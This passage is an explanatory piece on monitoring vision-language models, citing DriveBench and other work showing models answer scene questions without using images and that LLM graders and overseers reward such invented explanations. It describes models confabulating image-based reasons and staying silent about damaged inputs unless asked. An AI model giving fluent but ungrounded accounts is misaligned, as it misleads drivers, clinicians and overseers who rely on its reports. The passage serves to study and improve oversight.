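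An automatic grader can miss that a model's answers about a driving scene aren't based on the image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested 12 VLMs on their benchmark, DriveBench, a set of questions about traffic scenes. The models answered with clean images, images damaged in 15 different ways, or no image. They often scored about as well without an image as with one, and a GPT grader also gave their invented explanations good marks.

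Part of the reason is that driving is mostly uneventful. In the dataset DriveBench draws on, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about what the car would do next. DriveBench rebalanced the answers for its own benchmark. The models it tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But any log of ordinary driving will have the same imbalance, so an overseer that looks only at the average score could miss a failed camera.

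Xie and colleagues also found that the models mentioned damaged images only when asked about them directly. A separate question about image quality is therefore a simple addition to check 1, though it can't replace a check outside the model.

Giving the overseer better information helps, but not enough to make it reliable. Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether responses were mirages, and gave it captions of the images that the model being judged had actually received. It flagged 96% of the responses that people labelled as mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its flags. That figure was 48% for a judge based on the older GPT-4o mini, which was given only the response.

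An operator can run the same checks on the overseer as on the model it oversees. If the overseer's verdicts hardly change when it gets no image, or another patient's scan, it is judging the text rather than the image. The overseer should also answer its own question about the image before it sees the other model's description, so that the description can't influence its answer.

Some checks on a description don't need a model. *EchoMERIT* (2026) presents a system for heart ultrasound that replaces language-model critics with fixed program checks on measurements, formulas, guidelines and whether a question is within its scope. It retries when something is missing and refuses questions outside its scope. The programs have no language prior, so a report's fluency doesn't affect their results. If a report gives the heart's volume as 120 ml when full and 50 ml after a beat, a program can confirm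 the report's claim that the heart pumped out 58% of its blood. But this check would also pass if the model had made up both volumes.
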